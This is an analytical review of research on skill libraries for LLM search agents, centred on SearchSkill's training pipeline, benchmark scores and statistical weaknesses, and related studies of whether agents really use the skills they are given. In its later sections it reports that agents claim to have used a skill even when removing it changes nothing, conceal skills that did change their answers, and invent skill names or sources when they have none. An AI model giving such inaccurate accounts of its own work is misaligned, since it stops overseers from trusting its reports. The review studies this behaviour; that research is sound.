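The history before selection, $h_t^{\text{sel}}$, contains the index. The history before the action, $h_t^{\text{act}}$, also contains the names of the selected skills and their cards. The first term trains the student to choose a skill, and the second trains it to act with the card in view. The two terms correspond to the two factors of the policy, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. The weight on answers drops to 2.0 in this stage. The program also removes any hint about which skill suits a question,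 so the student has to choose from the index.

Hu and colleagues publish the commands for building both sets of data. The first-stage command takes the teacher's runs as input, and the second-stage command also takes the library file. The student therefore learns to associate a name such as "relation-chain-decomposition" with short, single-link queries before it trains with the card that explains the name.

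The first stage also involves more training, with two passes through the data at a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with one pass at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in the second. Both stages use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original Qwen weights unchanged. Most of the change in the added weights probably happens in the first stage, when the student learns to imitate labelled searches, much as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student may already have formed many of the habits that the cards describe before it starts to read them.

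### Select, read, act

After training, the agent answers a question with the following loop. Its inputs are the question, the trained policy, the frozen library, a retriever and a limit on the number of steps.

1. The program makes an index of the library and puts it in the history with the question.
2. Select: the model writes the name of one or more skills.
3. Read: the program adds the full cards for those skills to the history.
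4. Act: the model writes a skill name again, followed by one search query or one answer.
5. If the model wrote a query, the program retrieves three passages, adds them to the history with a fresh copy of the index, and returns to step 2.
6. If the model wrote an answer, the program returns it with a record of the run.
7. If the model wrote neither, or has reached the limit, the run ends without an answer.

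A SearchSkill agent generates text twice for every action. If a question takes two searches and an answer, the agent generates text six times, compared with three for an agent without a library. SearchSkill is stricter about malformed actions than Search-R1, in which the program prompts the model to think again.

The model names a skill in step 2 and again in step 4, so the two names can differ. The published algorithm does not compare them, and it records the name from step 2.

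*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's verified runs into skills and, like SearchSkill, separates choosing a skill from reading it. Each skill has a short descriptor with its name, description and conditions of use, and the agent reads the full procedure only after selecting the skill. A keyword search first ranks the descriptors against the task, whereas SearchSkill gives its model the whole index at every step, which is practical with 20 cards but would be less practical with thousands. *Learning by Doing* also logs retrieval and use separately, because an agent may retrieve a skill and then not use it.

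### The Emus question

In one of their printed runs, Hu and colleagues show the loop working on an awkward question, which asks when conscription began in the "country having Emus during the war setting The Things They Carried". *The Things They Carried* is a book of short stories about US troops in the Vietnam War. The capital letter in "Emus" is a clue, since EMU stood for Experimental Military Unit, an Australian-American helicopter force in that war. The reference answer is 1964.

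The Search-R1 agent copied the whole description of the country into its first query. The retriever returned an article about the Emu War, a 1932 Australian operation against emus, and another about emus in general. The agent concluded from these that the country was Australia, which was correct, but for the wrong reason. It then searched for when Australia introduced conscription and got a general history covering several periods. It had never identified the war in the question, so it guessed the First World War, included that guess in two more searches, and ended with a stray search marker instead of an answer.

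The SearchSkill agent selected bridge-entity-search, and the program loaded the card. The agent's first query combined the book's title with "emus country". The results didn't give a country, but they placed the book in the Vietnam War. The second query, "'Emu' Vietnam War country", led to the Experimental Military Unit and from there to Australia. The third was "Australia conscription introduced". The returned passage distinguished Vietnam-era national service, which began in 1964, from earlier schemes. In the last step, the agent declared both verbatim-evidence-span and bridge-entity-search, and answered "1964".

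The SearchSkill agent's third query is almost the same as the Search-R1 agent's second, and neither mentions a war or a date. Both agents had to choose from several possible years in a history of conscription. The SearchSkill agent could pick the right one because it had already established which war the question meant. If the card was responsible for this difference, its main contribution was to make the agent resolve the clues before searching for the date.

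The card wasn't an ideal match either. Bridge-entity-search is for questions with one hidden entity, and this question hides both a war and a country. Relation-chain-decomposition would have fitted better. With temporal-anchor-carry-forward, the agent would have put "Vietnam War" into the third query and depended less on a helpful passage. The agent succeeded with a seed skill, although discovery had since produced more specialised ones for this kind of question. No card could have supplied the fact that EMU was a military unit, which the agent learned by putting "Emu" and "Vietnam War" in the same query.

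### Why keep discovery and training apart

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for the separation. One is that the student shouldn't have to work out the skills from the labels in its training examples. The generator can compare thousands of questions and write down what they have in common, so the student only has to learn when to use the result. This is a good reason to write the procedures down, but a weaker reason to finish them before training starts, because a student could also learn from cards that were still changing.

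The other reason for the rounds is that a model will choose badly if it has to choose among many skills for long chains before it can do simple lookups reliably. The rounds therefore establish lookup and grounding skills first, then bridges and comparisons, and long chains last.

This second reason applies more clearly to the library than to the student. The library grows gradually, but the second stage of fine-tuning uses its final version, so the student has all 20 skills in its index from the start of that stage. The first stage of fine-tuning prepares the student by having it imitate labelled actions before it has to choose from the index. The library's gradual growth may still help the student indirectly if it leads to cards with clearer boundaries.

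A practical advantage is that fine-tuning is cheap compared with discovery and the teacher's runs. Building the data, including the library, cost $416.13 in GPT-5.4 usage, while both stages of fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.21 hours on four GPUs. Developers can also give the same library file to another model without repeating discovery.

### What reaches the student

The library file contains the skills' names and the text of their cards, but not the history behind them. Neither the student nor a person reading the file can tell which failures led to a card, which drafts the generator abandoned, or whether a card became protected after hundreds of successful runs or just one. Anyone shortening the library would have to check the discovery records or test the cards again to find out how strong the evidence for each card is.

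The teacher's runs are a second link between the phases and contain information that the cards don't. The student can learn from them how GPT-5.4 words a query, how much evidence it gathers before it answers, and which card it chooses when several would fit. A developer who edits a card changes only the first link, unless the teacher also produces new runs. During development, Hu and colleagues rebuild the runs affected by each accepted change to the library and reuse the rest.

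Some results from training also feed back into discovery. The questions given to the teacher include a few that earlier trained policies had failed, for instance by selecting a poor skill or answering with an intermediate entity, and the teacher demonstrates a better run on each. Discovery and training are separate within each cycle, but across the project the researchers used what they learned from trained agents to decide what the next one should practise.

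## Whether explicit skills beat skills learned from examples

Writing cards, testing them and training a model to choose among them is extra work, and its main justification is accuracy. An agent that picks a written procedure before each search should answer more questions correctly than one that has learned only from examples or rewards. The argument needs five premises:

1. Search agents miss answers because they write poor queries or stop at the wrong time, which a written procedure could correct.
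2. Training with a library gives a more accurate agent than training on a strong model's searches alone.
3. The extra accuracy comes from reading the cards during a run.
4. Discovery in rounds produces better cards than a handful of general ones, or a library written in one go.
5. A model can write the cards, so developers don't need a human expert.

Some of these could be true and others false. For example, if training with a library helps but reading the cards doesn't, a developer could delete the library after training.

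### The main scores

The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. "Base" and "instruct" refer to the model before and after instruction tuning. Search-o1 prompts the model to search without training it further. The columns show the five question sets that supplied SearchSkill's training questions, and the average also includes PopQA and Bamboogle.

| Agent | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average of seven |
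|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | 30.94 | 57.20 | 31.50 | 27.50 | 11.00 | 32.99 |
| Search-R1, base | 39.50 | 56.00 | 35.50 | 40.50 | 9.00 | 36.70 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 39.66 | 60.51 | 40.00 | 37.50 | 16.00 | 38.68 |
| R1-Searcher++ | 38.42 | 59.65 | 37.50 | 37.50 | 13.50 | 39.68 |
| SearchSkill, instruct, Qwen's own skills | 37.60 | 60.00 | 39.50 | 40.50 | 14.00 | 38.60 |
| SearchSkill, base, GPT-5.4's skills | 40.89 | 60.01 | 42.00 | 47.00 | 14.50 | 42.34 |
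| SearchSkill, instruct, GPT-5.4's skills | 41.60 | 61.04 | 43.00 | 44.50 | 15.50 | 42.21 |

SearchSkill beats R1-Searcher++, the best reinforcement-learning agent that Hu and colleagues ran, by 2.66 points when it uses skills from GPT-5.4, but is level with Search-R1 when it uses skills that Qwen wrote for itself. The pattern is similar for the 3-billion-parameter models, where SearchSkill averages 36.94 with GPT-5.4's skills and 34.87 with the small model's own, compared with 33.14 for the better version of Search-R1.

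The average gives every set the same weight, although the sets differ in size. Hu and colleagues list 1,000 test questions for each single-lookup set, 200 each for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and 125 for Bamboogle. One Bamboogle question therefore counts as much as eight from Natural Questions. The listed sizes can't be right for every row, because a percentage score on 1,000 questions has at most one decimal place and several of the single-lookup scores have two. Some agents may have been tested on different samples of those questions. The scores on the three 200-question sets are all possible with 200 questions.

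The table also omits the strongest 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. In Search-R1's original evaluation, the base model trained with PPO averaged 43.1, higher than either SearchSkill score. The two evaluations didn't use identical questions, but the GRPO versions averaged 35.0 and 39.6 in the original and 36.70 and 38.68 in this table, so the results seem roughly comparable. It is safer to say that SearchSkill matches good reward training than to say that it does better.

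None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the library. Search-R1 learned from rewards on its own attempts, while SearchSkill with GPT-5.4's skills imitated a much stronger model, so imitation might account for the whole difference.

### Imitation without a library

Hu and colleagues' most important result for the performance argument comes from a control in which they trained the same instruct model on GPT-5.4 trajectories without a library. This model averaged 37.93, so imitating GPT-5.4 was not enough to beat Search-R1. SearchSkill, which has a library, averaged 42.21, or 4.28 points more than the control.

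SearchSkill's gain over the control is uneven across the seven datasets. SearchSkill scored 12 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (44.5 against 32.5) but 2.5 points lower on MuSiQue (15.5 against 18.0). The averages imply a gain of about 4.1 points per dataset across the other five. Without 2WikiMultiHopQA, the average gain would be about 3.0 points.

Two hundred questions is a small test. If an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

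$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For SearchSkill on 2WikiMultiHopQA, $p = 0.445$ and $n = 200$, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.3 points for the control. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.3^2}$, or about 4.8 points. The observed difference of 12 points is 2.5 times that, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.5 to 21.5 points. The library probably helped on this set, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

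The MuSiQue difference is easier to dismiss because 2.5 points (36 correct answers against 31) is well below a standard error of 3.7.

The same calculation for the average of all seven sets, using the listed sizes, gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the difference between two agents. The gain of 4.28 points over the control is nearly three times the standard error. The lead of 2.66 points over R1-Searcher++ is less than twice the standard error, and its 95 per cent interval just includes zero. These intervals are probably a little too wide if the agents answered the same questions, since both would tend to fail on the hard ones. But they account only for the choice of test questions, and retraining the same agent with its examples in a different order would also change the scores somewhat.

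It's odd that the library shows no benefit on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. The last round of discovery added three cards for long chains, and if written procedures help an agent keep track of a long search, the benefit should appear there. One possible explanation is that 2WikiMultiHopQA builds its questions from templates and logical rules, so a card such as the kinship procedure fits many of them almost exactly. MuSiQue's questions are less regular, so a general instruction to take one link at a time may help the agent less. Another is that the agent fails on MuSiQue for reasons no card can fix, such as a retriever that doesn't return the needed passage.

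Even so, the premise that a skill library adds something to imitation has fair support. The evidence comes from one control with one teacher and one student, tested mostly on questions from the same sources as the training data.

### What the control leaves mixed together

SearchSkill differs from the control in both training and testing. In training, the model learned to name a skill before each action, and then practised with the cards in view. When it answers test questions, it also has the index and the selected cards in its context. The control has none of this, so the gain of 4.28 points could come from the training, from the cards in context, or from both.

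Training could help even if the model gets no cards at test time. Naming a skill such as "parallel-attribute-compare" before writing a query forces the model to classify the question first, which may produce a better query. The labels also group the training examples, so a model trained on searches for 500 comparison questions under one name may learn what they have in common faster than a model trained on the same searches without labels.

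SearchSkill also generates text twice for each action. Some of its advantage could come from the extra step before it issues a query, and any other structured step at that point might provide the same benefit.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of reading the skill library, Hu and colleagues changed the library while keeping the same trained agent. In one test they removed the skill cards but kept their names, and in the other they removed both. Accuracy fell on most question sets in both tests, though never catastrophically. With the empty library, the agent made up skill names, such as "search-wiki-entity", and kept searching. On Bamboogle, where accuracy did not fall, it used more searches on 30.4 per cent of the questions.

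Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to the model's habit of splitting questions, which it learned from its teacher's runs. This makes the third premise harder to establish, because the model's weights already contain much of what is on the cards.

The size of the fall in accuracy when the cards are removed indicates how much accuracy comes from reading them. If the average fell from 42.21 to 41, reading would account for about 1.2 points of the 4.28-point gain, and training for the rest. If it fell to 38, reading would account for nearly all of the gain. A fall that is general but not catastrophic is compatible with either case.

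Even an exact figure could overstate or understate the value of the cards. The agent's second stage of training always placed a card after the selected name, so some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar format, which would exaggerate the cards' value. But when the names remain, they carry part of the instruction, so the test would miss some of that value. A better test would replace each card with irrelevant text of the same length, removing the advice but keeping the format. It would also help to give the cards to the control agent, which has learned to search without them.

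The cards probably have some effect while the agent searches, but the trained agent can do much of its work without them. No one has yet measured how much of the gain depends on reading the cards.

### Whether discovery improves the library

The cards could be useful even if the four rounds of discovery are not worthwhile. SearchSkill begins with six general cards, and a developer might do well enough with only those.

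Hu and colleagues tested this by giving the trained agent the six seed cards in place of the finished twenty. Accuracy generally fell again. But the agent had trained with all twenty names in its index. Asked about someone's father-in-law, it would look for the kinship card, find it missing, and have to choose from a smaller set it had never practised with. The result indicates that an agent trained on the full library uses the added cards. It doesn't show whether an agent trained from the start on the six would do just as well, which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to run discovery.

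A second comparison is closer to that decision. Building the library in stages scored 36.44, while building it in one go scored 31.46. These scores come from a different evaluation set than the main table's, so they shouldn't be compared with 42.21 or with the control's 37.93. But the difference of nearly 5 points is a little larger than the whole gain from adding a library to imitation, which suggests that a badly constructed library could be worth little or nothing.

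It is less clear why the staged library was better. Hu and colleagues emphasise the order, with simple lookups first and long chains last. But staging also gives the generator several chances to see failures and revise its cards, and it may change the number of cards and what each one covers. Four rounds on randomly mixed questions might have worked as well as four rounds of increasing difficulty, so the evidence supports careful construction more than this particular curriculum.

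### Whether better queries explain the gain

The first premise concerns the mechanism. If agents miss answers because they search badly, an agent with better procedures should search differently, and the difference should lead to more correct answers. Hu and colleagues measure search behaviour with four diagnostics, each averaged over the four multi-hop sets:

- First query copy is the share of runs that open with a copied query. Lower is better.
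- Atomic-hop query is the share of all searches that aim at a single fact. "Most populous city in the United States" is atomic, while a query for the first African American mayor of that unnamed city is not.
- Average search is the number of searches per question, where fewer is better.
- Correct within three searches is the share of all questions that the agent answers correctly using no more than three.

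The last of these reflects both how accurate an agent is and how few searches it uses. An agent that answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, but needs a fourth search for a quarter of those, scores 30. It could raise its score by answering more questions correctly or by searching less on the ones it already gets right.

Hu and colleagues report fewer copied first queries, more atomic queries and more correct answers within a small search budget. This is good evidence that SearchSkill changes how the model searches, but weaker evidence that the change produces the extra accuracy, because the cards recommend the same behaviour that the first two diagnostics measure. An agent that followed the cards would score well on both even if the advice were useless. An agent could also learn to write short, single-fact queries by copying GPT-5.4, without a library.

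In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) measure these two kinds of result separately. They generated about 1,000 tasks, mostly in programming, from 500 published skills, and had 19 combinations of agent and model attempt each task with and without the skill. A judge model gave each attempt one score for following the skill's instructions and another for completing the task. A skill that raises only the first score has changed how the agent works without improving the result. In these terms, copied and atomic queries come close to measuring instruction-following, and exact match measures completion.

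One case printed in SearchSkill shows that an agent can search well and still answer wrongly. The question was when the president who set the two-term precedent took office, and the correct answer is 30 April 1789, the start of George Washington's presidency. The Search-R1 agent sensibly began by searching for the president who set the precedent. The passage it retrieved mentioned both Washington and Franklin D. Roosevelt, who broke the tradition, and the agent misread it and picked Roosevelt. It then searched for the year Roosevelt took office and answered "1933". The agent would still do well on the diagnostics for copying, atomic queries and number of searches, because it made only two searches, neither query copied the whole question, and the second was aimed at a single fact.

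The evidence on stopping is also mixed. Across 725 multi-hop questions, the 7-billion-parameter SearchSkill agent made 2.98 searches on average, 0.60 of them after it had retrieved a passage containing the answer. Some of these extra searches were presumably justified, since a passage can contain the right name before the agent has any reason to select it. Hu and colleagues then gave the agent a short round of reward training that penalized duplicate searches. The average fell to 2.48 searches, with 0.42 after the answer had appeared. Exact match over the four sets did not improve, going from 35.35 to 34.20, so wasted searches can't have been a major cause of the agent's remaining errors.

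The printed failures show that copied queries and poor decisions about when to stop searching can make an agent miss the answer. Measuring how often this happens, and how much of SearchSkill's gain comes from correcting it, would require comparing the questions on which the query improved with those on which the answer improved.

### Who should write the cards

The instruct model averaged 42.21 with GPT-5.4's skills and 38.60 with Qwen's. In each version, the model that wrote the library of skill cards also produced the training trajectories, so the student both read that model's cards and imitated its searches. The 3.61-point difference could therefore come entirely from the searches, and doesn't show that GPT-5.4 writes better cards.

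Qwen's trajectories were a narrower sample. Of its 8,000 attempts, 2,859 passed the filter. Qwen succeeded on 1,063 of 2,247 HotpotQA questions (47 per cent) but only 221 of 1,876 MuSiQue questions (12 per cent). The student therefore saw few examples of long chains, all of them chains Qwen could already solve.

The self-written version still did surprisingly well, averaging 38.60, while the control, which imitated GPT-5.4 without a library, averaged 37.93. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 40.5 against the control's 32.5. Overall, a small model with its own cards and its own successful searches was about as accurate as the same model imitating a far stronger one. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that a library can make up for a weaker teacher.

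Selection could also explain this result. Qwen's training kept only the searches that ended in a correct answer, and training a model on its own successes helps even without skills. To measure what the self-written cards contributed, a researcher would need to train Qwen on its own successful searches with no cards. The published control uses GPT-5.4's searches instead, so it can't isolate the cards' effect.

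Independent evidence on self-written skills is much less favourable. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and office work, each attempted with and without curated skills. Contributors had taken these skills from public repositories or their own experience, and a program checked each result. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

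For three combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the agent wrote skills for the task, then tried to use them in a fresh session.

| Software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Jiang and colleagues cite a loss of 1.3 points, but that result comes from an earlier release of the test, with 86 tasks and seven combinations. Because the test changed, the difference doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares the current 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and finds 79 in common, some with altered instructions, skills or environments.

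These results seem to contradict SearchSkill's, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are much stronger models than Qwen2.5-7B, but the reasons for the losses mostly resolve the conflict. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, chosen for extreme results. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never opened its skills, so their content can't have affected the outcome. Claude Code wrote skills and solved the task in the same trial, and on one task the writing used up the run before the agent had saved a solution. SearchSkill avoids both problems because its agent has to select a skill before every action and its library is complete before any test question arrives.

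A third cause is more relevant to search. On a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill included a confident statement that the measurements were in millimetres, along with a conversion by a factor of 1,000. In both runs, the agent used the skill without question and gave a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well. A wrong search card could cause similar errors, for instance through an instruction to trust the first passage that mentions a date.

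Li and colleagues' result counts only partly against SearchSkill, because Qwen tried its cards on questions with known answers and could revise those that failed. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote procedures without solving the task, so they had no such feedback. The two results are compatible if testing explains the difference. Models seem able to write usable cards when known answers can expose the bad ones, but are unreliable without that check. Testing is easy for search questions with reference answers, but a developer whose agent writes market reports would have no measure comparable to exact match.

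The benefit of curated skills is probably smaller in ordinary use than the 16.6-point average suggests. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and drew their skills from the top quarter by quality. They also acknowledge that skills add text to the context, and that they did not test irrelevant text of the same length. SearchSkill's no-cards test lacks the same control, which makes it hard to interpret. Neither of the benchmark's conditions involves training on examples, so it tests whether written advice helps, but not whether it helps more than imitation.

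Li and colleagues' results offer some guidance on how to write a skill card. Tasks with short skill documents gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length documents gained 21.5, while those with the longest gained 0.7. The longest group had only five tasks, though, and tasks that need long instructions may be harder to help with anyway. Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases they examined, the skill usually prescribed one heavy procedure without instructions for when to avoid it or what to do if it failed. SearchSkill's cards are designed to prevent this, with fields for when to apply a skill, what to avoid and when to continue.

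A good skill card also has to match the abilities of the model that will use it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, gave the same skills to nine combinations of model and software on the 87 tasks. On 32 of the tasks (36.78 per cent), the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Their records of the runs show agents struggling to carry out or adapt a recommended procedure. GPT-5.4 may therefore write cards that describe excellent searches but are too hard for a 7-billion-parameter student to follow. Qwen's simpler cards might suit that student better.

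SearchSkill's published scores can't separate the effect of the skill cards from that of the search trajectories, because the same model always produced both. It would help to train one agent on Qwen's trajectories with GPT-5.4's cards, and another on GPT-5.4's trajectories with Qwen's cards. A library written by an expert human searcher would also be worth testing, since Hu and colleagues compare only libraries written by models.

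## Whether a skill's name tells you what the agent did

A developer might want a skill library for the record it leaves, even if it didn't improve accuracy. When the SearchSkill agent answered the mayor question, its log contained the name "relation-chain-decomposition" before each of its two queries, while the Search-R1 log contained only queries. Calling the SearchSkill agent more interpretable for this reason could mean three different things.

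The weakest claim is that a person can read in the record which procedure the agent named and look up its text. A stronger, causal claim is that the agent searched for the city first because it had loaded that card, and would have acted differently without it. The third claim is that someone who had read the card and the history so far could roughly predict what the agent would do next.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If a card describes a habit the agent already has, a reader can use it to predict the next query, even though deleting the card would not change what the agent does. A card can also change the agent's behavior in a way no reader would expect. A developer investigating a wrong answer needs to know whether the card affected what the agent did, while one deciding whether to deploy the agent mostly needs to know whether the card predicts what it will do.

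### What the log establishes

SearchSkill's log reliably shows which card the agent was given, because the program loads a card as soon as the agent names it. Many systems lack this guarantee. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) sampled 100 runs per agent and found that agents opened the skill file they had been given in about 48 per cent of runs. Forcing them to use the skill raised this to 94 per cent.

An agent can declare several skills in one step, as it did at the end of the Emus run, and nothing then indicates which of them shaped the answer. The name the agent repeats before acting can also differ from the one in the log, though a developer could fix that by recording both. It is harder to tell whether the agent followed the card, and no improvement to the log would settle that.

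### Taking the skill away

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* tests the causal claim with a method called BACKTRACE. An agent answers the same question with and without a skill, using the same model, prompt and decoding settings. After each answer, the agent gets a separate request to report which skills it used, without changing the answer. The researchers can then compare the agent's report with the effect of removing the skill.

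They applied the method to BackroomBench, a set of 300 logic puzzles and 283 competition mathematics problems. The puzzles use invented words to stop models from relying on memory. In one, Alex is a numpus, and a chain of rules leads from numpuses through two other invented kinds to the conclusion that Alex is loud. The agent has to answer true or false, and each answer is correct half the time. Every puzzle also contains false trails, and an agent that applies a certain rule backwards ends up on a trail to the wrong answer.

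The main skill for these puzzles, Forward Chaining, contains a procedure for applying rules in one direction only. The researchers tested each model with no skill and under six other conditions:

- the correct skill;
- a paraphrase of it;
- a misleading version that permits backward steps;
- an irrelevant skill written for another kind of task;
- a name swap, in which the Forward Chaining procedure appears under the name "Contradiction Checking"; and
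- a content swap, in which the name "Forward Chaining" appears above the procedure for Contradiction Checking.

The two swaps test whether the benefit comes from a skill's name or its procedure. If it comes from the procedure, it should remain when the names are swapped and disappear when the contents are swapped. If the name is enough, the opposite should happen.

The table gives results on the logic puzzles for six of the twelve models. The middle columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no skill. The last two columns show how often removing the correct skill changed the answer and how often the agent said it had used that skill.

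| Model | Accuracy, no skill (%) | Correct skill | Name swap | Content swap | Answer changed (%) | Use claimed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39 | +49 | +43 | +7 | 56 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | +52 | +50 | −1 | 56 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | +17 | +16 | +1 | 29 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | −5 | +2 | −1 | 29 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 58 | 0 | +1 | −3 | 38 | 99 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

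For the first three models, the benefit clearly comes from the procedure, not the name. GPT-5.4-nano gained 49 points with the correct skill, 43 with the right procedure under the wrong name, and only 7 with the wrong procedure under the right name. Someone who saw "Forward Chaining" in a log of the content-swap runs could not have told from the name that the forward-chaining procedure was missing.

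The finding rests on the two GPT-5.4 models. Among the other nine, the correct skill changed accuracy by between −5 and +3 points, so there was little benefit for either swap to preserve. The two GPT-5.4 models also started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because of the false trails. The skill contained a warning against the exact mistake that the puzzles encourage, which is a more favourable setting than most skills will have.

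### What agents say they used

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* defines an agent's reliance on a skill by whether removing the skill changes the final answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_{\text{skill}} \neq d_{\text{none}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\text{skill}}$ is the answer with the skill and $d_{\text{none}}$ is the answer without it. Together with the agent's own statement, these answers give four possible outcomes.

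| | Agent says it used the skill | Agent does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the skill changes the answer | Faithful explicit use | Silent uptake |
| Removing the skill leaves the answer unchanged | Performative use | Correct rejection |

In one case of silent uptake, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly answered "False" to the question about Alex. It answered "True" when an irrelevant skill called Problem Formalization was in its context, and then reported that it had not used the skill.

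Performative use was far more common. When given the correct skill for the logic puzzles, the twelve models claimed to use it in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, but removing it changed 1 to 56 per cent of their answers. The six models tested on mathematics claimed use in 87 to 100 per cent of runs, but removing the skill changed 7 to 20 per cent of their answers.

The researchers also asked whether an agent's claim to have used a skill helped identify the runs in which the skill mattered. The skill changed the answer in 34 per cent of all 3,600 logic runs and in 32 per cent of those where the agent claimed to have used it, so the claim didn't help. This is largely because agents made the claim in 95 per cent of runs, so it could not be used to rule out many.

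Three other signals did little better. The skill had changed the answer in 37 per cent of the runs whose reasoning mentioned forward chaining, but only 7 per cent of all runs mentioned it. The skill had changed the answer in 31 per cent of the runs whose reasoning resembled the skill's text, and in the same share of the runs where a judge model marked the skill as having mattered.

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* summarises the agreement between claims and reliance in an attribution fidelity score:

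$$\text{AFS} = \frac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}}$$

where $n_{11}$ counts runs of faithful explicit use, $n_{10}$ silent uptake and $n_{01}$ performative use. A score of 1 means that the agent claimed a skill exactly when it mattered. GPT-5.4-nano claimed the correct skill in all 300 logic runs, and the skill changed the answer in about 168 of them, which gives 336 / (336 + 132), or 0.72. This is one of the highest scores in the experiment, but the agent earned it by always making the same claim about a skill that often mattered. GPT-5-mini made the claim just as automatically and scored 0.01, because it could already solve the puzzles. The score is therefore a poor guide to which model reports its skill use more carefully.

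The definition of reliance misses cases where the agent followed a skill to an answer it would have reached anyway. On 200 easier puzzles, eight models answered everything correctly with and without the skill, and *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* counts all their claims as performative. Some of those agents may have worked through the rules as the skill prescribes. "Performative" is a harsh word for that, since the test shows only that the skill was unnecessary.

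The definition also counts changes that have nothing to do with the procedure. The correct skill changed 38 per cent of GPT-4.1-nano's answers and the irrelevant one changed 37 per cent, and neither improved accuracy. Almost any added text seems to have changed this model's answers. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 56 and 10 per cent, so most of the changes must have come from the content of the correct skill. Comparing each skill with an irrelevant text measures its influence better than comparing it with no text.

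Even with these corrections, the claims look unreliable. The researchers also ran teams of agents that had no skills, then asked which skills the team had used and who had supplied them. On the logic puzzles, the teams named at least one skill or source in 59 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues emptied SearchSkill's library, its agent kept inventing skill names.

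### Changes that the final answer hides

A skill can also change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* looked for such changes by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt each of 49 software tasks once with a skill and once without. The average pass rate rose by 0.3 percentage points and did not change on 45 of the tasks, so someone who looked only at results would conclude that the skills did nothing.

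The audit compares the two runs step by step. A program sorts each run's events into reading, writing, executing, searching and thinking, and groups them into phases such as implementation and validation. It then lines up the corresponding parts of the two runs and records where they differ. It found 696 differences. Fixed rules then looked for five kinds of influence, and found 522 instances:

| Kind of influence | What the rule looks for | Instances (approx.) |
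|---|---|---|
| Edge-case prompting | Extra checks for cases that the skill lists | 186 |
| Surface anchoring | Text copied from the skill that does not suit the project | 184 |
| Concept bleed | Additions that the task did not call for | 99 |
| Redundant exploration | Extra work that leads to the same result | 42 |
| Procedural scaffolding | Steps from the skill that the other run lacks | 11 |

The experiment ran each task only once per condition. Two runs without a skill would also differ, and the audit didn't measure by how much, so the 696 differences can't all be attributed to the skills. The surface-anchoring cases are stronger evidence, because the rule requires a phrase of at least three words or symbols that appears in both the skill and the agent's work, but not in the run without the skill. The rules have not been checked against human judgments.

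With that allowance, the audit corrects the impression left by BACKTRACE, which looks only at final answers. BACKTRACE would count a claim of skill use as performative even if the agent had copied half the skill into its code, as long as the code passed the same tests. A test of SearchSkill's names should look at the agent's queries as well as its answers, because queries cost money and determine what evidence a person can check afterwards.

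### Activation and Rescue

Hu and colleagues have their own measures of whether skills matter. They take the library's four groups of cards and examine 725 multi-hop questions. For each group $c$, they calculate

$$\text{Activation}(c) = 100\,\frac{|A_c|}{725}, \qquad \text{Rescue}(c) = 100\,\frac{|N_c|}{|A_c|}$$

where $A_c$ is the set of questions on which the agent used at least one skill from the group, and $N_c$ is the subset that it answered correctly with a necessary contribution from that group. Suppose the agent used bridge skills on 400 questions and answered 160 of those correctly, and that the bridge steps were necessary in 120. Activation would be 55.2 per cent and Rescue 30 per cent.

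GPT-4o-mini judges whether the group's steps were necessary. Its input is the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer, the skill names, and each query with its results. The steps count as necessary if the answer would lose a required fact, link, comparison or correction without them, and the judge must cite the steps that support its decision. Routine formatting and repeated information do not count.

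A skill group's rescue score depends heavily on the agent's accuracy, because wrong answers stay in the denominator. The agent answered about 35 per cent of the 725 questions correctly, so a group used on every question could score no higher than about 35 per cent, however good its cards were. A low score may only mean that the agent tends to use those skills on hard questions.

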